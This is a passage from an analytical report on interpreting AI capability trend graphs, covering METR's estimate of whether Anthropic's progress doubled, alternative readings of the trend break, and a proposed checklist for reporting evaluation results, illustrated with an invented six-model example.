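A jump and a steeper slope can each explain the same gain. In the invented case, the index gains 28.5 points in a year, after earlier gains of 15 points a year, so the ratio is 1.9. If 4 of the 28.5 points came all at once with a larger model, the other 24.5 give a slope 1.63 times the old one. Four points is about three months of progress at the old rate, so even a small jump can move the ratio from just below the threshold to well below it. Treating those points as a jump also lowers the forecast for the following year by 4 points,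 unless another jump comes.

dprkay then considered timing. If Mythos helped Anthropic's researchers to work faster, its influence should appear in later models only after some delay, because researchers have to learn to use it and training takes months. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview raised the ratio to 1.69. The plot with an immediate change of slope makes more sense if the earlier Opus 4.5 began the acceleration.

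Leaving Mythos out had the opposite effect. The remaining models gained 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two trends can't both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that the smaller models were catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, which is called distillation. If so, readers of a plot without Mythos could mistake temporary catching up for a lasting rate of progress.

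METR's report argues against a jump as the sole explanation, and dprkay agrees. They disagree about whether to include a jump as well as a change of slope. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and dprkay first took this to be why METR did not fit a jump. But the remark may apply only to the slope. Compute could have jumped without its long-term growth speeding up if Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with unusually little and then returned to the trend with Mythos.

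Despite these doubts, dprkay ends up close to METR, concluding that the current rate may well be about double the old one, though for much of 2026 it was more like 1.5 times. The apparent break could also be due to chance, because the error bars are wide. dprkay allows that accurate scores might show a single straight line or a smooth acceleration.

A different vertical scale could also change the ratio. Rescaling preserves the ratio of slopes at the break, but METR compared average slopes over long periods at different levels of the index. If another S-curve fitted the benchmark scores equally well but made each point near the top of the scale a tenth smaller, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7.

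### One company or the whole industry

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the estimates might differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts that began that year, offers a third reading in a post about METR's assessment. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist finds that the ECI's trend break of 2024 belonged to OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled and whose models led the field for a while afterwards. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in 2024. Their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in the ordinary ECI without internal models or the AECI. Each company therefore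 had one doubling, at different times, and the industry's rate didn't double twice.

A hypothetical case shows how this could lower an industry-wide estimate. Suppose OpenAI's scores rise by 8 points a year until late 2024 and by 16 a year afterwards, while Anthropic's rise by 9 a year until late 2025 and by 18 afterwards. OpenAI leads until Anthropic overtakes it in 2026. Anthropic's slope doubles at its own break, but when it takes the lead, the slope of the leading score increases only from 16 to 18, a ratio of 1.125. METR's ratio of 1.4 lies between 1.125 and 2.

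Combining companies' figures can also produce an acceleration that no single company had. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a commercial example. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. If OpenAI starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while Anthropic grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

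The table shows how much these choices change the result. The last column compares each ratio with a twofold increase, without applying the policy's stricter baseline.

| Choice | Rate relative to the earlier rate | Compared with a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Just below, with 2 inside the interval |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | Below or above |
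| Models from all developers | 1.4 | Below |
| dprkay: a jump with Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 | Below |
| dprkay: the same, with a ten-week delay | 1.69 | Below |
| nostalgebraist: Anthropic's public models on the ECI | About 2 | At the threshold |

Every estimate is above 1, so these plots generally indicate that Anthropic sped up, but they don't establish that it doubled its pace. The policy's threshold concerns Anthropic's progress, so the company's own models are a more natural comparison than the industry-wide 1.4 for deciding whether the threshold has been met. The 1.4 figure may be more relevant to someone forecasting the whole field.

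### What caused the faster progress

Redrawing the graph can't show whether the policy's second condition is met. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It also thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

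nostalgebraist has a different candidate. OpenAI's scores sped up in 2024, when coding agents were too weak for anyone to credit them, and the usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's later break looks similar: a sudden doubling, with a roughly straight line before and after. It could therefore be the same change in training methods, arriving a year later. On this view, METR could be right about the slope while Anthropic still failed the second condition.

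The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A one-off change in training methods would give Anthropic a faster but steady pace, as nostalgebraist thinks it did for OpenAI. A graph could distinguish the two only if it included enough models after the break to show whether the slope is still increasing. Even then, a rising slope would favor the feedback explanation but not prove it, since growing staff or budgets could also cause one.

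Hiring is a plausible alternative explanation for the acceleration. dprkay counts two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report who mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. Another researcher favoured a non-AI factor that readers can't assess because it is redacted in the published version.

The policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, which is a much lower standard than proof. METR's 80% guess arguably meets that standard even if nostalgebraist is right about part of the increase. Cotra's conclusion therefore depends less on what caused the increase than on whether Anthropic's rate, observed or expected, is twice its fastest earlier rate. Much of the evidence that could help answer that question is redacted.

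## Reporting standards for evaluations used in risk and policy decisions

Outsiders could settle more of these disputes if developers published the numbers behind their graphs and said in advance how they would interpret them. Several organisations have issued guidance on what evaluation reports should contain, but most of it covers sample sizes, error bars and test conditions, with very little on graphs.

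### What current guidance covers

The statistical advice is the most developed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions its authors could have asked. A model's score is then an estimate of its underlying skill. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

*√(s × (1 − s) ÷ n),*

where *s* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

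Miller recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions with every score. The standard error should be larger when questions are related, because five questions about one passage provide less information than five about separate passages. On one reading test, allowing for this tripled the standard error. To compare two models, analysts should subtract their scores question by question, which removes much of the noise from differences in question difficulty. Even then, under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Miller suggests layouts for tables but not for graphs.

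In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover the number of questions, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results. A developer also has to say which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. If some details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

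None of the 28 criteria concerns a graph's axes or a claim that capabilities have jumped. Developers can give scores in the text, in a table or in a clearly labelled graph. McCaslin and colleagues encourage a plot of the full spread of results but don't require one. Another criterion is that developers forecast when a later model might reach an important threshold. Such a forecast usually extends a trend, so it can depend heavily on the scale the developer uses.

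Developers publish these results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to McCaslin and colleagues, such reports often omit basic details of the method or modify a published test without clearly explaining the change. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. That may have improved the test, but a line joining scores from before and after such a change could show a jump or drop caused by the new format rather than by a difference in capability.

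Government guidance is newer. In January 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a voluntary draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. The trade publication Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends including confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims suitably.

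*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document says evaluators should define what they are measuring before they run a test. If they refine the procedure between runs, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Interpretation of results is outside the document's scope. It notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning roughly that the test is sound and its results hold outside the test. An evaluation could meet all three requirements and still have its results plotted in a misleading way.

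*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist for authors that contains the most specific advice on plotting results. Under the checklist, authors should say what their error bars represent, such as variation between random starting points, and avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027, so there is still time to propose adding advice about trends.

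### Six models and a threshold of 50

A hypothetical case shows the limits of the existing guidance. A company tests six successive models on the same 100 tasks, all from one kind of dangerous project. Its safety policy requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 50. Each model is trained with three times as much compute as the one before, except model 5, which is trained with nine times as much as model 4.

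| Model | Training compute (model 1 = 1) | Correct out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0–4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0–4% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0–5% |
| 4 | 27 | 3 | 1–8% |
| 5 | 243 | 20 | 13–29% |
| 6 | 729 | 60 | 50–69% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a common method for percentages. The formula also reproduces an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), in which 83 correct answers out of 100 give an interval from 74% to 89%.

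Miller's simpler formula gives almost the same interval for model 6, from 50.4% to 69.6%. But for model 4 the interval extends below zero, and for models 1 and 2 it has no width, which wrongly implies certainty that they could never succeed. The formula assumes a large number of questions, and 100 is too few when scores are this close to zero, as are many of the scores on which claims of sudden change depend.

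The intervals show that chance can't explain the rise from 20 to 60 and that the first four scores are hard to tell apart. They don't show whether model 6 made a jump or whether the company could have predicted its score.

### A proposed checklist

The list below is a proposed standard for reports in which the shape of a trend could affect a risk or policy decision. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

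| What to report | Evidence that it would help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The values behind each plot | Strong: re-analyses have changed several conclusions | Some loss of confidentiality |
| Linear and logarithmic versions, when the report claims a sudden change | Strong that the axis affects readers, weak that showing both helps | A second graph |
| A finer metric beside each pass/fail score | Strong for some tasks, mixed for others | Writing and checking rules for partial credit |
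| The number of questions and the spacing of models or checkpoints | Strong, and mostly arithmetic | Almost none to report, more to improve |
| Individual tasks, seeds and companies beside the average | Strong for tasks and companies, mostly from small models for seeds | Extra training runs |
| A mark on any truncated range | Weak | Almost none |
| The points without fit lines first | Moderate, with inconsistent results | A second version of the graph |
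| The test for a trend break and its baseline, fixed in advance | Strong that these choices matter, indirect that fixing them helps | Less freedom to respond to surprises |
| How the decision changes under reasonable alternatives | Moderate, from case studies | Staff time and a less definite conclusion |

### Values, axes and range

Publishing the values lets readers do many of the other checks themselves. Critics of emergent abilities could rescore LaMDA's answers only because the outputs were public. In the invented case, the company would gain little by withholding the six scores, since anyone could read them off its graph. Training compute is more sensitive. The company could publish ratios, as in the second column of the table above, but a competitor who knew the compute for one model could then calculate the rest.

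On a linear axis, the successive gains are 0, 1, 2, 17 and 40 points, so model 6 appears to have jumped. On a logarithmic axis, the score triples from model 3 to model 4, rises 6.7-fold at model 5 and then triples again, so model 5 appears to have jumped instead. Two analysts could therefore report a jump at different models. A logarithmic axis can't show the zero scores of models 1 and 2, so the company could draw them as arrows pointing down from 4%, the top of their interval.

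Showing both a linear and a logarithmic graph won't help readers who ignore the less familiar one. A heading on each could help by stating the question readers can answer with it, such as "How many more tasks did each model complete?" for the linear graph and "By what factor did the score grow?" for the logarithmic one.

Marking a truncated range has the weakest support, since visible breaks in the axis did not reliably reduce exaggeration in the truncation experiments. The mark is still worth including because it takes almost no effort to add and can alert careful readers. If a decision depends on a threshold, the graph should at least include that threshold. Plotting software might end the invented company's axis at 60, which would put model 6 at the top. On an axis from 0 to 100, the threshold is halfway up and model 6 is a little above it.

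### Partial credit, spacing and resolution

Suppose each of the 100 tasks has ten steps, and graders also record the share of steps each model completes. The six models complete 50%, 57%, 63%, 70%, 85% and 95% of the steps. If the steps succeed independently, these shares would produce almost exactly the six pass/fail scores. Step completion was therefore rising from model to model even where the pass/fail scores were flat.

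The gains in partial credit are 7, 6, 7, 15 and 10 points. Model 5 still looks like a break, mostly because it had nine times the compute of model 4, while each of the other models had three times the compute of the one before it. Per tripling of compute, the gains are 7, 6, 7, 7.5 and 10 points, which is at most a mild acceleration.

The rise in pass/fail scores also looks less sudden once the compute spacing between models is clear. If the success rate tripled with each tripling of compute and reached 60% at model 6, the expected scores would be about 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 2, 20 and 60. On a 100-question test, nobody could reliably tell that pattern from the observed scores of 0, 0, 1, 3, 20 and 60.

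Finer metrics removed only some of the published jumps, so real results won't always be this neat. The threshold should stay on the pass/fail score because a dangerous project requires completing whole tasks, but the finer score can still be better for forecasting the pass/fail score.

Work that passes a test may still be unusable. A study in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. Partial credit adds another risk because graders have to decide what counts as a step. The International Network warns that automated grading can shift an evaluation towards whatever a machine can score easily, and recommends checking automated grades against human judgments on a representative sample.

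The number of questions affects the decision as well as the shape of the graph. A model with a true success rate of 60% would score significantly above 50% on only about half of all 100-question tests. With about 195 questions, it would do so roughly 80% of the time. Asking each question several times often takes less work than writing new ones. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5.

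### What the average contains

Suppose the 100 tasks cover four stages of the dangerous project, with 25 tasks in each. Model 6 could have completed 15 tasks at every stage, or it could have completed all 25 in each of the first two stages, ten in the third and none in the fourth. Both patterns give a score of 60, but if the project fails without the fourth stage, the second is much less alarming. It still leaves some cause for concern, because a score of 0 out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

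Scores can also jump without a matching gain in capability if developers train on published test questions, deliberately or not. ISED therefore recommends keeping a large part of each test set private and using it as a control. If model 6 completed 45 of 50 public tasks but only 15 of 50 equally difficult private ones, exposure to the public tasks would probably explain much of its improvement.

The company trained each model only once, so it can't know whether a second run of model 6, with a different random seed, would also score 60. Repeating a large training run just to draw a better graph would rarely be worth the cost, but the company should at least say that each point represents one training run. If the claim concerns the whole industry, the report should also show each company separately, because the combined trend can accelerate even when no single company's trend does.

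More detail also gives readers more chances to find a pattern that isn't there. The company can limit this by naming the important subgroups, such as the four stages, before the test and labelling any others as exploratory.

### Fit lines and the test for a trend break

Korting and colleagues recommend that economists start with a graph that has no fit lines. That recommendation held when they weighted false positives and missed jumps differently. If a graph plots only six models, a close fit by two connected straight lines is weak evidence of a trend break, because the lines have four adjustable values (a starting height, two slopes and the position of the break).

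Leaving out the fit would create a different problem, because experts estimated the size of jumps less accurately than a statistical method did. The company should therefore show the points alone first, then add the fitted lines with an estimate of the change in slope and its uncertainty.

That estimate depends on the baseline. Suppose the company's policy also required a review if progress doubled. The table compares the last step, from model 5 to model 6, with four baselines that use only earlier models. The final column shows the score each baseline would have predicted for model 6.

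| Baseline | Earlier rate per tripling of compute | Last step relative to baseline | Forecast for model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in score | 4 points | 10 times | 24 |
| Latest gain in score | 8.5 points | 4.7 times | 28 or 29 |
| Average gain in partial credit | 7 points | 1.4 times | 43 |
| Average growth of the score since model 3, on a logarithmic scale | 2.7-fold | 1.1 times | 54 |

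Progress more than doubled by the first two measures but not by the last two. A company that chose its baseline after seeing the scores could report either result without falsifying anything. Real policies that set a threshold on the rate of progress have the same problem.

To prevent this, the company could write down the metric, the scale, the baseline models and the size of change that would count as a break before it tests model 6. For full credit under STREAM, a developer must say whether it registered its interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. NIST has argued that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results. Writing that model down before the test would leave less room to adjust it afterwards.

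Registration would not stop a company from choosing a favourable test, particularly if it could already roughly predict how the new model would perform. An outside evaluator could reduce that risk by choosing or reviewing the test. A fixed test might also miss an unexpected kind of change, such as a new training method that affects only long tasks. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to change an interpretation after registering it if they disclose the change. The company could then report both the registered result and the revised one.

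### How the decision changes

The company has to decide whether model 6 has crossed the threshold. Several reasonable rules lead to different conclusions, even though a score of 60 seems to settle the question.

| Rule for requiring safeguards | Value for model 6 | Safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| The score is at least 50 | 60 | Yes |
| The lower end of the interval is above 50 (Wilson's formula) | 50.2 | Yes |
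| The lower end is above 50 (exact binomial method) | 49.7 | No |
| The lower end is above 50, allowing for related tasks | 41 | No |
| The upper end is at least 50 | 69 | Yes |

The fourth row is based on the assumptions that the tasks come from 20 projects, five from each, and that this doubles the standard error. The second and third rows use equally acceptable methods and differ by only half a point. It would be odd for a safety decision to depend on that difference.

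The choice between the rules should depend on which mistake is worse. Requiring clear proof that the score is above 50 protects the company from unnecessary safeguards. For a severe risk, it seems more sensible to act when the upper end of the interval reaches 50, which protects the public from a missed danger. Model 5 wouldn't have triggered that rule, because its interval ended at 29%.

Test conditions can matter just as much. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, one model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with better supporting software. It reaches 63.7% when it also gets more computing resources and five attempts at each question, with only the best attempt counted. A threshold of 50% therefore means little unless the policy specifies the conditions. And if a company improved its testing software between model 5 and model 6, a graph of their scores would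 combine that gain with any improvement in the model.

The choice of plot more directly affects an earlier decision. After testing model 5, the company had to decide whether to prepare the stronger safeguards before training model 6. The two forecasts based on gains in the score were below 30, which suggested there was plenty of time. The forecast based on partial credit was 43, close enough to the threshold to justify preparing, and the logarithmic forecast was above it. A report with only the first forecast could have led the company to start much too late.

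The logarithmic forecast came closest here, but the scores are invented, so they can't show that a logarithmic scale is generally better. The forecast will also soon fail, because another threefold rise would take the score to 180 when the maximum is 100.

One of METR's *Notes*, by Alexander Barry, examines how different modelling assumptions affect its time-horizon estimates. METR's assessment of Anthropic also gave a range of estimates from different analyses. Reporting a range is more honest than giving one number, but it can let a company pick the end it prefers. The policy should therefore specify in advance which analysis will be decisive, or require action if any analysis on an agreed list crosses the threshold.

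### Objections to a standard set of plots

Some of this information is too sensitive to publish. Per-task results on a weapons test could show which steps a model can help with, and training details could help competitors. ISED suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reports that several developers already share many details with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes, so some of the necessary relationships exist. Such an organisation could redraw the plots privately and state whether the conclusion still holds. However, readers would have to trust its judgment, and METR's partly redacted assessment of Anthropic shows how much disagreement can remain.

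Showing every version of a graph could also clutter a report. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), lists a trade-off between how informative documentation is and how easy it is to understand and maintain. The invented company could choose between two vertical scales, two metrics, two horizontal axes (date and compute) and two sets of models (all of them or only record-setters), which makes 16 possible graphs. Few officials would study them all. The main report could have one graph, chosen in advance, and a second if the company claims a sudden change. The rest could go in an appendix, or readers who have the data could plot them.

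So many versions also make selective reporting easier. A company could feature the least dramatic version in its safety report and the most dramatic one in its marketing. Choosing the main graph in advance would make this harder, and publishing the values would make it easier to detect.

Companies might also game the standard, and ISED warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage this. If regulators looked for large gains between neighbouring models, the invented company could release an intermediate model that scored 40, turning one 40-point gain into two gains of 20. Plotting scores against compute would show this, because the extra point would fall between the other two and the slope would be just as steep.

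Finally, this reporting takes time. Amironesei and Dunietz note that extra documentation can delay a release but can also speed one up by making information easier for a company's own staff to find. Most of the checklist requires only data that a careful evaluator already has, but partial credit, larger test sets and repeated training runs can be expensive.

ISED recommends matching disclosure to a system's risk and potential impact, and the same principle could determine how much of the checklist a company completes. Model 3 got one answer right and its interval had an upper limit of 5%, so the company could reasonably publish only the score, the number of tasks and the test conditions. Model 5 scored only 20, but the company should have completed the full checklist for it because forecasts for its successor ranged from 24 to 54.
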